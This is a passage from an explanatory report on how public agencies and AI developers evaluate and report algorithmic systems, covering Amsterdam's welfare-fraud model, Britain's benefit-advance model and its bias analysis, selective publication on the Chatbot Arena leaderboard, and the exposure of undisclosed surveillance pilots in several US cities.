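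The council gave three main reasons, according to openresearch.amsterdam. The model treated characteristics such as year of birth as signs of risk, which the council considered discriminatory. The model also used a great deal of personal data to find a small number of irregular applications. Finally, the council was worried that the city was using algorithms on its citizens without enough transparency or democratic control.

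The city accepted part of this advice. It removed age and other variables that might introduce bias, and reduced the number of variables overall. But it kept to its plan to test the model on real applicants, and the council stopped taking part.

The council gave its advice two months before the city had the first results of the pre-pilot, so it was not reacting to bad error rates. In its letter, the council said that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and called the experiment "disproportionate". At that rate, about 30 of every 1,000 applicants would have committed fraud, and even a model that made no mistakes would have to process personal data about all 1,000.

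No error table can answer this objection. A table that compares groups shows whether a system treats them alike, but a system can treat everyone equally badly. If a city chose whom to investigate by tossing a coin, it would flag the same share of blameless people in every group, but it would still be a bad system. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) makes a similar point about software that predicts which American defendants will reoffend. Even if the software made as many mistakes about Black defendants as about White ones, one could still object to detaining people for crimes they have not committed.

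The city had a reasonable reply. Staff already read every application, and catching a mistake early may spare the applicant from repaying benefits later. The register entry listed preventing such debts among the pilot's aims. "Investigation-worthy" also covered more than fraud, so 3% understates the share of applications with something to find. These points weaken the council's case, but a city still has to weigh the debts it might prevent against the intrusion, and the people who bear both can say how much each matters to them.

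The project manager, de Koning, doubted that the council would ever have supported Smart Check, because there was "too much emotion" in the group about the benefits system. He may have been right, and if its members would have rejected any model, their rejection of this one is weak evidence about its design. But their objection to using age was still specific enough for the designers to act on. There was also a reason for the emotion, since an algorithm had helped Dutch authorities falsely accuse tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud.

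The council also did not predict the pilot's failure. One member, Anke van der Vliet, said afterwards that the group had opposed it partly because it might discriminate. But the council had singled out variables such as age, which the city removed, while the live results raised concerns about women and Dutch nationals. Consultation can reveal what people are unwilling to accept, but measuring error rates still requires a test.

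The council's complaint about democratic control proved justified sooner. Elected city councillors learned of the pilot only in March 2023, the month officials had planned to start it. Elisabeth IJmker, a Green councillor, said the city council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote. The city later estimated the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants, and IJmker and a colleague wondered whether the money would have been better spent on staff who could contact people in person. Evaluating the model only against caseworkers can't settle that question either.

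### Why officials can't guess what claimants want

An agency might hope to avoid such arguments by relying on an opinion poll or its officials' sense of what claimants want. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) tested how well this works in three studies with a total of 3,249 participants in the United States and Britain.

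In the first study, 987 Americans compared a public servant who would take eight weeks to decide a welfare application with an AI program that would be up to six weeks faster but would wrongly reject between 5% and 30% more people. They rated their preference for 36 combinations of speed and error, from 0 (definitely a public servant) to 100 (definitely the AI). Some answered for themselves, while the rest had to imagine the other group's view, with claimants answering as taxpayers and non-claimants as claimants. The second study did much the same with 1,462 people in Britain, about half of whom received Universal Credit.

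| | US | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Extra wrongful rejections people would accept to save one week | 2.4 percentage points | 5 percentage points |
| How much lower claimants rated the AI | 5.9 points | 5.7 points |
| How far non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings | 6.4 points | 4.2 points |
| How far claimants underestimated non-claimants' ratings | 4.8 points | 0.9 points (not significant) |

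The differences between claimants and non-claimants are modest. When the AI was as fast and accurate as a public servant, British ratings had a standard deviation of 28.7 points, about five times the average gap between the two groups. Many claimants must therefore have been more willing to use AI than the average non-claimant, so the gap doesn't show that claimants as a group reject it.

The guesses were still poor. In the American study, non-claimants overestimated claimants' ratings by slightly more than the real gap between the groups, so they would have done about as well by giving their own opinions. In Britain, Dong and colleagues paid people for accuracy, though only 3p for each guess within five points of the other group's average, and non-claimants were still off by about three quarters of the gap. The researchers also found no credible evidence that people guessed better if they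 knew claimants or had previously claimed other benefits.

A general poll has a different problem, because claimants are a minority and have little effect on the average. Suppose claimants are a fifth of the population and give a system an average rating of 34, while non-claimants give it 40. The poll's average will be 38.8, nearly five points above the claimants' rating. A survey of residents in general, like Baltimore's on the surveillance planes, can show whether a city supports a programme while obscuring the views of the people most exposed to it.

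In the third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI programs. Claimants gave speed about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but the two groups gave accuracy similar weight. Non-claimants overestimated how much claimants valued speed. A well-meaning official who assumes that claimants want their money as quickly as possible, even if that means a few more mistakes, might design the wrong system.

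Telling British participants that they could appeal to a human made no statistically significant difference to their preferences. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025), a summary from the institute behind the study, reports that the option to appeal slightly increased trust but did little to change people's view of the AI. An agency may need appeals to correct its mistakes and its labels, but it shouldn't expect them to make an unwelcome system popular.

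Participants were recruited online and made hypothetical choices. None of the studies tested officials, who may understand claimants better than the general public does. The first two studies took place in 2022, when fewer people had used AI. Amsterdam's model also chose whom to investigate and did not reject anyone. The results are therefore a reason to ask claimants about a particular pilot, but they can't replace asking them.

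A survey alone wouldn't have been enough in Amsterdam. Dong and colleagues asked about speed and errors, but the Participation Council's main concerns included privacy and democratic control, which a claimant could not have expressed on a scale from 0 to 100. But 15 people are too few to show how common their views are. An agency could begin with open discussions to find out what claimants object to, then survey a larger sample about those objections.

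### What openness contributed

Amsterdam could consult the council only because it was willing to tell council members about the model. The city's openness also let outsiders check its work. When journalists requested the model's code and documents in January 2023, the city supplied them immediately. In earlier investigations, agencies had resisted such requests for months or years, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*.

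European privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applicants' records, so the journalists wrote their own tests. City officials ran these on the real data and returned only totals for each group. The journalists found from these totals that the model was more likely to wrongly flag parents.

The arrangement depended on trust, because the city could have returned false figures. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of this, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But officials could not reproduce their original split of the data into training and test sets, and some figures for the corrected model differed from those in the city's published report by more than rounding could explain. Keeping an exact copy of the data and code used at each stage would have avoided this.

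There is little sign that openness spoiled the evidence. The public could see from the register entry that the model used information about applicants' homes, income, assets and earlier benefits. Applicants can't easily change most of these, and staff could check them against documents.

However, openness did not give the pilot a comparison group or a sensible threshold, and it did not prevent premature claims. The register entry said that the pilot would determine whether the new method was better, but also stated as fact that the model was better than staff at identifying applications worth investigating. A reader could learn a lot about Smart Check from that page and still get the wrong idea of how well it worked.

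Public scrutiny may also have cut the trial short. De Koning wanted about 12 more months to test and improve the model. But in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out discrimination. He later said that other parties would rightly have criticised him for continuing with a biased algorithm. A secret pilot might have run long enough to produce a firmer answer, though applicants would have faced more needless investigations.

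The city went back to having caseworkers screen applications, even though its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in its welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it.

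## Reporting the results: Britain's benefit-advance model and selective publication

Nobody can learn from Amsterdam's promised report on bias among its staff until the city publishes it. An operator that does publish can still mislead people by choosing which results to release. A council might try new traffic lights at ten junctions, find that waiting times fell at five and rose at the other five, and announce only the five improvements. Every figure would be correct, but readers would wrongly conclude that the lights generally reduce waiting times.

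Britain's Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to pick out suspicious requests for Universal Credit advances. Before publishing any figures, the department announced that it had no immediate concerns about bias. It also announced that the model was saving money five months before it disclosed how small the savings were.

### From the first trial to the first published figures

The department disclosed in its 2021–22 accounts that it was trying out the model. It later piloted similar models for claims involving partners, self-employment, savings and housing, according to UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning*. Evidence about the first model therefore mattered to decisions about several others.

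In one of its annual reports, the department wrote that its analysis of the model raised no "immediate concerns of discrimination", but it left out the results. It worried that publishing them would help fraudsters, according to *DWP's annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project. An internal analysis from February 2024 was similarly reassuring, although it found statistically significant disparities related to age, disability, marital status and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that the Public Law Project obtained this analysis through a freedom of information request.

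Those disparities did not necessarily make the model unfair. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* reports that the model scores almost a million requests a year, and with so many requests even a trivial difference can be statistically significant. Readers needed to know how large the differences were to judge whether they mattered, but the department did not even mention the differences in its published conclusion.

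Members of Parliament pressed for more, and Neil Couling, a senior official, promised them analyses overseen by staff who did not run the system, according to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias DWP tells concerned MPs*. The Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, concluded that the department "has not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department then agreed to publish its analysis of bias, according to the Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. It published the analysis on 17 July 2025.

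The department's worry about fraudsters was reasonable up to a point, because a fraudster might use a table of the groups that the model seldom flags to choose whom to impersonate. A table showing how often the flags in each group were right would be much harder to exploit. The department could have published that second table years earlier and withheld the first.

### What the 2025 assessment found

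The Department for Work and Pensions analysed requests from April 2024 to March 2025 and calculated two rates for each group of claimants. One was the share of requests that the model referred to an employee as high risk. The other was the share of those referrals that the employee refused to pay, which the department counts as correct referrals. It then compared each group with the largest group of its kind:

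relative likelihood = group's rate ÷ comparison group's rate

If the model referred 3% of one group and 2% of the comparison group, the relative likelihood would be 1.5. The department considered the difference too small to be "notable" if the relative likelihood was between 0.80 and 1.25, even if the difference was statistically significant.

| Group | Comparison group | Relative likelihood of referral | Relative likelihood that a referral was correct |
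|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| Reported an illness | Reported no illness | 0.37 | 0.55 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the 0.97 for non-UK nationals.

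The results for older claimants are the most worrying. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but was right about them little more than half as often. The figure of 49.24 for people aged 66 and over is less important than it looks, because they made only 0.1% of the requests. Most people of that age can't claim Universal Credit, and those in the data qualified through a partner or had moved from an older benefit.

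That figure does, however, limit how often the model can have flagged people, a rate the department has kept secret. The model can't have referred more than 100% of the oldest group, so it can't have referred more than about 2% of claimants aged 35 to 44 (100 ÷ 49.24).

The result for non-UK nationals is harder to interpret. If UK nationals and other nationals each made 10,000 requests and the model referred 100 of those from UK nationals, it would refer 227 of those from other nationals. If employees then refused 20 of the 100, they would refuse about 44 of the 227. They would clear the other 80 requests from UK nationals and about 183 from other nationals.

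The British model wrongly flags a much larger share of non-UK applicants than of UK applicants, which is the standard Amsterdam chose. But its flags were about equally accurate for both groups, as one would expect if more of the requests in non-UK nationals' names were fraudulent. The department adds that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so these requests may not come from non-UK nationals at all. The equal accuracy is reassuring only if employees judge both groups alike.

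The department tested fairness by checking whether its two ratios were consistent, meaning both above 1 or both below 1. The model passed for couples because it referred them less often and employees also refused them less often. The department called this a "good" outcome. But a referral was only a quarter as likely to be correct for a couple as for a single person. The model referred couples 83% as often as single people, but it led to refusals of couples only about a fifth as often (0.83 × 0.24). This suggests that the model referred couples far too often. It also passed for claimants who reported an illness, even though referrals of them were correct only about half as often.

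### Missing groups and missing percentages

Age was the only legally protected characteristic that the department measured. It knows claimants' ages from their dates of birth, but for most other characteristics it relies on an optional questionnaire. It uses the answers only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants respond, and too few of the people the model flagged did.

A minimum response rate is sensible, but it left the department unable to say whether the model was fair to women, disabled people or ethnic minorities. In evidence to MPs, Amnesty International argued that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). The department could have picked a few hundred flagged claimants at random and tried harder to get their answers.

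The department also wrote that nationality, reported illness and being in a couple are not protected characteristics. Illness and disability do differ in law, as do being in a couple and being married. The claim about nationality is more doubtful, because the Equality Act 2010 defines race to include nationality.

A more basic problem is that the department published these ratios, like its figure of 2.9 for the model's effectiveness, without the percentages behind them. Without those percentages, readers can't tell how much the share of wrong referrals differed between groups. The 0.58 for people aged 55 to 65 could mean that 20% of referrals were correct in the comparison group and 11.6% in the older group. In that case 80% and 88.4% were wrong, a ratio of 1.1, which is well within the department's acceptable range. But if 80% and 46.4% were correct, then 20% and 53.6% were wrong, a ratio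 of 2.7.

The department's other figures suggest that most flags were wrong. It estimated that fraud and error in 2024–25 came to no more than £60 million out of £0.8 billion in advances, or 7.5%. If no more than 7.5% of requests were fraudulent, a model 2.9 times as effective as random selection would be right about at most 22% of the people it flagged. This is a rough estimate, because the share of money lost isn't the same as the share of requests that are fraudulent. The department could replace it by publishing a single number, the share of flags that were correct.

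### "Minimal concerns" and a decision to retrain

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment and that it should keep using the model. It also wrote that the model was "not working as effectively as we would expect" for some age groups, and decided to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality.

These statements are consistent, because a model can be worth improving without being bad enough to switch off. The department argued that the disparities do little harm because an employee always makes the decision and a refused claimant can ask again. Half of the flagged requests that employees approved were paid within a day, while the typical unflagged request was paid on the same day.

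The argument has gaps, though. A median delay of one day doesn't show how long the worst-affected claimants waited, and it leaves out anyone whom an employee wrongly refused. Both matter because people ask for an advance when they can't pay their bills. The department also described retraining as routine maintenance, but it later listed only two reasons for retraining in its official record of the model, a significant fall in performance and disparities found by a fairness assessment. The department had found disparities, so "minimal concerns" understated its findings.

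The department was also vague about the model's benefits. In July 2025 it wrote that the model had "contributed to more than halving the estimated scale of the problem" and was delivering measurable savings. That December its most senior official, Peter Schofield, told MPs that the model had directly saved less than £5 million in three years by identifying about 7,000 requests that employees refused (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*).

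That is less than £1.7 million a year. The original problem was about 100,000 suspect claims over 18 months, worth £100 million to £150 million, so the model can directly account for only a small part of the improvement. Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. They may well have, but he offered no comparison to show it. He also wrote that the department had no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances. This is odd, because the random sample behind the figure of 2.9 should give at least a rough estimate. When Trendall asked whether the savings had exceeded the cost of the model, the department did not say.

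The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens in Britain, investigated whether the model disadvantaged them. According to its report, *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), officials showed IMA staff classified information that persuaded them nationality "is not a risk factor in the model". Such confidential access is valuable, but other features can act as proxies for nationality, as Amsterdam's designers knew. The IMA also concluded that the European citizens it protects faced no greater risk of disadvantage. This conclusion and the department's table could both be right, because those citizens are only some of the non-UK nationals in the table, but the IMA couldn't publish the evidence.

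In October 2026 an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals the department had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The minister gave none of these figures, replying that the department does not use such models "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). This may be literally true, because the model refers requests to an employee for review, but the minister could have pointed the MP to the age figures the department had already published.

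The department sent the Public Accounts Committee an "effectiveness assessment" of the model in July 2026, which the committee published in September as *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). There appears to be no second fairness assessment to compare with the first. The department has also begun testing AI to choose which existing Universal Credit claims to review, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026). It would help the people deciding whether to expand that test to know whether retraining fixed the older model.

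### Choosing the measure after seeing the results

There is no evidence that the department tried several tests of fairness and published the most flattering one. The assessment contains too many embarrassing figures for that to be likely. But outsiders can't rule it out, because they first saw the test alongside its results. Medical researchers reduce this suspicion by registering a trial and publicly naming its main outcome in advance.

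Registration may greatly reduce the share of trials that report a benefit. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, only two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

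In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some other measure related to heart disease. If they had been free to present that measure as the main one, about half of the trials could have looked successful, much as in the earlier period.

This is a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed around 2000. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether more of the later trials had tested treatments against existing drugs, which would make a benefit harder to show, but about the same share used a placebo (60% before and 64% after). Drug companies supported nearly all of the later trials, which should have made positive results more likely. A shortage of effective new heart drugs is harder to rule out. The registry opened only in 2000, and 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before then, so some researchers may have registered their main outcome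 years after starting work. Registration probably explains part of the fall from 57% to 8%, but the study can't show how much.

Simple arithmetic shows why the choice of measure matters. By the usual standard, a useless system has a 2.5% chance of appearing to produce a significant improvement on any one measure. An agency might track ten measures, such as fraud, debts, appeals, complaints and staff time. If they are independent, the chance that at least one shows a false improvement is:

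1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22%

An agency that reports all ten gives readers a chance to spot the fluke. If it reports only the improvement, readers may think it made one prediction and got it right.

### The best of ten equally good versions

Choosing among several versions of a system has the same effect as choosing among several measures. Suppose a developer makes ten versions of a chatbot, each with a true score of 1,200. The tests are slightly unreliable, so the measured scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, it will usually be above 1,200.

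If the errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the expected highest score is:

true score + (standard deviation × m)

Here m depends only on the number of versions. For ten versions it is about 1.54, so the published score will be about 15 points too high on average.

| Versions tested | Expected inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 6 points |
| 3 | 8 points |
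| 10 | 15 points |
| 27 | 20 points |
| 50 | 22 points |

The first few extra versions add most of the inflation. A rival with a slightly better chatbot, whose true score is 1,210, would on average score 1,210 in a single test and rank below the developer's 1,215. The developer could remove the inflation by testing the winning version again and publishing only the new score, because the winner is no more likely than any other version to be lucky a second time.

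If the versions differ in quality, picking the highest scorer is a sensible way to find a better one. The developer should still expect that version's score to fall on a second test, because part of its lead was probably luck.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Something similar happened on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks AI models by popular vote. A user types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. This blinding is useful because it stops people from voting for a famous brand. The site turns the votes into scores. A 15-point lead means that users would prefer the higher-ranked model only about 52% of the time, but it can move a model up several places when many models have close scores.

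Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some developers test several unreleased models at once and publish only one score. They found 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and ten from Google. They found none from academic laboratories and suspected that only some developers knew about the option. Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

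To see how much luck was involved, they secretly submitted two identical copies of one of Cohere's models. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and models from four other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points (a standard deviation of about 10), so a 17-point gap is unsurprising. In a second test, two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, though some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality.

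The researchers' estimates for larger numbers of variants are less convincing. In one place they report that testing ten variants raises the best score by about 100 points, and in another that testing 20 raises it by about 50. By the formula above, the first estimate requires scores to have a standard deviation of 65 points and the second 27. Both are far larger than the error in the test with identical copies. A technical reply, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the result depended entirely on how much variation the researchers had assumed. Its simulation of 50 identical variants produced an effect about a tenth as large as the one it disputed.

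The two sides were partly answering different questions. Identical variants score differently only because of luck, whose effect shrinks as votes accumulate, while real variants also differ in quality. With 2,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, the standard deviation from luck should be roughly 8 points. Picking the best of 27 equally good variants would add about 16 points, enough to affect a close ranking but far less than 100. Meta's actual gain is unknown because its variants were probably not equally good and it may not have chosen among them by score alone.

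The Decoder reported that the site's operator, then called LMArena, defended private testing as a legitimate way to find the variant that users like best. That is a good defence of the testing, but it doesn't justify hiding the losing variants' scores. In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena promised to state explicitly that every developer could test multiple variants, and argued that the bias disappears quickly as new users vote.

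New votes reduce the bias. If a model starts with 2,000 votes that overstate its score by 16 points and then gets 6,000 unbiased ones, the overstatement falls to about 4 points. But developers advertise their scores on the day they release a model, when the bias is largest. At the time, the site announced scores once a model had received 2,000 votes, including votes cast before its release.

Singh and colleagues wanted the site to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. A limit alone would still leave about 8 points of inflation in the example above. Publishing every score would let readers see how many attempts the winner had needed.

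Separately, Meta had promoted Llama 4 using the score of an experimental version that it had customised to please voters and that differed from the model it released to the public. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the operator said that Meta should have made this clearer. The operator also added the public version to the site.

The site, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. Under the version dated 30 April 2026, a developer must confirm in writing that the model it tested is identical to the one it will release. Arena marks the score as preliminary at launch and removes the model from the leaderboard if the public can't use it within two weeks of the score's publication. These rules make it harder to test one model and release another, but a developer could follow them all and still test 27 variants, as long as it released the one whose score it published.

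## What happens when an undisclosed pilot becomes public

Arena kept its leaderboard running after researchers revealed its private tests, and it later tightened its rules. A police force or welfare agency that hides a pilot may not get the chance to fix its rules and carry on, because it depends on legitimacy, which means that the public and its overseers accept its right to act as it does. An agency can have legitimacy without being popular. Drivers who hate speed cameras may still accept that the police can install them, but they may stop accepting it if they learn that the police hid cameras all over town without asking the council.

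An agency that loses legitimacy can lose evidence too. Suppose a welfare agency secretly flags 1,000 people and plans to follow their cases for two years. A newspaper finds out after six months, and the agency abandons the pilot and stops collecting data. By then it has recorded most of the payments it stopped but hardly any successful appeals, because an appeal takes about a year. The incomplete data make the software look better than it was. People who feel deceived may also refuse to answer surveys or hand over their payslips in the agency's next trial.

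It is less clear how often exposure ends a pilot, or whether the secrecy is to blame when it does.

### Four systems after exposure

| System | How people found out | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Palantir's software in New Orleans | The Verge reported on it in February 2018 | Within weeks, the mayor's office said it would not renew the agreement |
| Baltimore's first surveillance flights | The press reported on them in August 2016 | The police dropped the programme after an outcry |
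| Compton's surveillance flights | Residents learned of a nine-day trial in 2012 about a year later | The sheriff's office did not sign a contract, because of poor image quality |
| Britain's benefit-advance model | The government disclosed the model itself, then released its analysis of bias under pressure | The government kept using the model and decided to retrain it |

Exposure seems to have ended only the first two. In New Orleans, the mayor's office announced its decision two weeks after The Verge's story, according to Type Investigations. The city had extended the free agreement three times, so the timing suggests that publicity prompted the decision. But the mayor, Mitch Landrieu, was about to leave office, and his successor might have dropped the software anyway.

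The publicity also gave defendants a reason to ask for records. Kentrell Hickerson challenged his convictions for racketeering and drug conspiracy because prosecutors had not disclosed any intelligence about him from the software. American prosecutors must give defendants evidence that might help to clear them. A judge agreed to hear the motion, which could have led to subpoenas for people who knew about the partnership. Their testimony might have shown which suspects the police had identified with the software, information the city's evaluators never had.

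By then, though, people had reasons to slant their accounts. Serpas, the former police chief, told The Verge that the police had used the software to identify possible members of three gangs, including the one Hickerson allegedly belonged to. The prosecutors' spokesman said it had played "no role whatsoever" in Hickerson's case. Both statements could be true, but a prosecutor defending a conviction has an interest in minimizing the software's role, just as Palantir had an interest in emphasizing it when it approached the Chicago police. Records that officers made while the software was in use would be better evidence than either man's statement.

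In Baltimore, the weak evidence from the secret flights became an argument against the public ones. When the police announced a second trial in December 2019, Brandon Scott, the city council president and later the mayor, said the first had yielded "zero pieces of evidence" that could be used to fight crime, Baltimore Beat reported. That was too harsh, because the Police Foundation had credited the images with helping some investigations. Scott had made a better argument the year before, when he said the police would have brought the council the data if the plane had been helping to solve one homicide after another. But the police had kept such poor records that they couldn't have produced convincing data even if the plane had been useful.

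Some of the distrust carried over too. Tre Murphy, a community organiser, called the plane's return another reason not to trust the police. McNutt, whose company flew the planes, seems to have foreseen the problem. His 2016 messages show that he pressed the police to disclose the first flights and that they ignored him. Still, a small majority of the residents surveyed in 2020 supported the planes.

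Reports disagree about how the Compton trial ended. Baltimore Beat reported that residents protested when they found out and that the programme was then cancelled. But Common Dreams reported that the sheriff's office declined a contract over image quality and that residents learned of the trial a year afterwards. The second account is more plausible, because the trial lasted only nine days and would have ended long before residents could protest.

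The British model may have survived because its existence was already public when the analysis of bias came out. The government could respond to critics by promising to improve a system they already knew about. A city council that first learns of a system from a newspaper has less reason to believe such a promise.

### Live facial recognition in New Orleans

New Orleans has since had another surveillance scandal, and this time public exposure did not settle the matter. Project NOLA, a nonprofit founded by former police officer Bryan Lagarde, gathers video from about 5,000 cameras on private property. In 2022 he added live facial recognition, which compares the faces of passers-by with a watch list. About 200 cameras now have it, and the list includes roughly 250 people, according to Michigan Public's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (2025).

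For at least two years, the live facial recognition system in New Orleans sent alerts to police officers' phones. Individual officers signed up through an app, and the city had no formal contract, according to Axios' *New Orleans may be first U.S. city to use live AI facial recognition* (2025). The arrangement resembled an undisclosed pilot in most ways, though it wasn't strictly a pilot because nobody had planned a decision at the end of it. Lagarde says he was always open about the technology, but many people in the city learned of it only when The Washington Post reported on it in May 2025.

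It was at least the third such discovery in New Orleans. The Lens' *New Orleans City Council bans facial recognition, predictive policing and other surveillance tech* (2020) reports that the council banned predictive policing and facial recognition in December 2020, a month after reporters showed that the police had been using facial recognition despite years of denials. The council loosened the rules in 2022, but the ACLU of Louisiana says they still did not permit live facial recognition by an outside group. Even after the scandal over Palantir, the police were evidently still not bringing new technology to the council first.

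The police superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, paused the alerts in April 2025, shortly before the Post published its story. She promised a review of how many officers had used them and what arrests had followed, which an evaluator would want to know. She still supported the technology and wanted the city to run its own network. Two council members proposed an ordinance to expand what the police could do, but one of them withdrew it that August after several postponements, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025). Meanwhile, Project NOLA kept sending matches to the state police and federal agencies.

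It is unclear how far the city's own officers stopped. Biometric Update reported that Project NOLA restored their remote access to its cameras after a meeting in November 2025 but left the live alerts off. *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (Stanley, 2026), by an ACLU analyst, describes emails from the same month in which officers sent Lagarde photographs of suspects so that his system could find them. The police dismissed a complaint about this, saying that such requests were not a "use" of facial recognition. The ACLU campaigns against the technology, but its account is compatible with Biometric Update's, because officers can ask for a search without receiving automatic alerts.

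All this would make the system harder to evaluate. Suppose the police solve 50% of robberies with facial recognition and 40% without it. An evaluator who compared the months before and after the pause should find a difference of 10 percentage points. But if officers quietly kept using the system in half of their cases, they would solve 45% after the pause, and the evaluator would find only half the true effect.

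The evaluator could also err in the other direction. According to Biometric Update, Project NOLA says police requests for ordinary video fell by nearly 80% after May, allegedly because supervisors had warned officers that they could face discipline. If losing that video also made robberies harder to solve, the evaluator would wrongly attribute the whole decline to the loss of facial recognition. The two errors might cancel out, but nobody could tell without a record of what officers used in each case.

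### When a supplier hides the pilot

A supplier's undisclosed pilot can also embarrass customers who had no part in it. Flock Safety sells cameras that read number plates. Its chief executive admitted in *Ensuring Local Compliance* (Langley, 2025) that the company had run "limited pilots" with federal agencies, including US Customs and Border Protection, and that some of its earlier public statements had been inaccurate. Officials in Santa Cruz, California, were among those who found that Flock's national network had been sharing their city's data without their knowledge, and the city voted to end its contract, according to Michigan Public (2026).

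The timing of cities' departures from Flock suggests that the hidden pilots were not the main reason for them. One campaign group counts 214 cities and counties that have dropped the company since 2021, TechSpot reported, and 90 of those did so in August 2026, a year after Flock's admission. That month, a Washington Post investigation found that more than 50 law enforcement officers had been accused, charged or convicted over misuse of number-plate readers, in some cases to track former partners, according to Fortune (2026). Cities also complained about the cost. The pilots may still have made officials readier to think badly of Flock.

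### The pilots nobody hears about

Studies of what happens after exposure can cover only the pilots that someone exposed. These are unlikely to be typical of undisclosed pilots, because journalists look for alarming stories and insiders are more likely to leak a pilot that angers them.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 secret pilots, 200 test a controversial system, such as a plane that films a whole city, and 800 test a dull one, such as software that sorts parking permit applications. Journalists uncover half of the controversial pilots and 5% of the dull ones. Of those they uncover, operators abandon 80% of the controversial pilots and 10% of the dull ones.

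| | Controversial | Dull | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret pilots | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Exposed | 100 | 40 | 140 |
| Abandoned after exposure | 80 | 4 | 84 |

A researcher who looked at the 140 known cases would find that operators abandoned 60% of them. If journalists had exposed all 1,000 pilots, operators would have abandoned 160 controversial ones and 80 dull ones, or 24% of the total. Even with perfect information about every known case, the researcher would overestimate the average secret pilot's risk of being abandoned after exposure by a factor of two and a half.

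Secret pilots can also fail for reasons unrelated to secrecy. Compton's planes, for example, took poor pictures. In 2001 the police in Tampa, Florida, tried live facial recognition on the streets of a busy neighbourhood. The ACLU later obtained the logs and found that the system had not identified anyone in the police database. Stanley recounts that the department then admitted it had not used the software for months because it didn't work. The ACLU made this negative result public, which was more useful to other cities than stopping the project would have been. Someone who saw only the publicity and the end of the project might have wrongly credited the ACLU with stopping it.

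Announced pilots collapse too, so a fair test would compare secret pilots with announced pilots of the same technology. Amsterdam consulted its residents, gave its code to journalists and still abandoned Smart Check. Dayton, Ohio, considered McNutt's planes after Compton, but activists objected so strongly that the flights never began, according to Baltimore Beat. Stanley writes that Chicago and Detroit invested in live facial recognition but never turned it on once they realised how much opposition it would cause.

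These opponents objected to the systems themselves. In Baltimore, Murphy responded to a public announcement by accusing the city of becoming a "police state". David Rocah, a lawyer at the ACLU of Maryland, doubted that the police would keep to any limits once they started using the planes. The police commissioner's remarks at the press conference gave that doubt some support. He said the programme was for murders, shootings, armed robberies and carjackings but could "evolve" to cover rape. Disclosing a trial in advance lets people raise such objections before it starts but doesn't resolve them.

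### A public pilot that broke the Constitution

Baltimore's second trial is the best evidence that a pilot can fail even when it is run openly. The police began holding public meetings about it in March 2020, though the pandemic forced them to replace two with online presentations. Local activists sued with the ACLU's help eight days after the city approved the contract, before the planes took off.

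The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and the police generally need a warrant to conduct a search. Watching someone walk down a public street is not normally a search. The courts had to decide whether the police were conducting a search when they photographed most of a city for about 12 hours a day and could later look up where people had gone.

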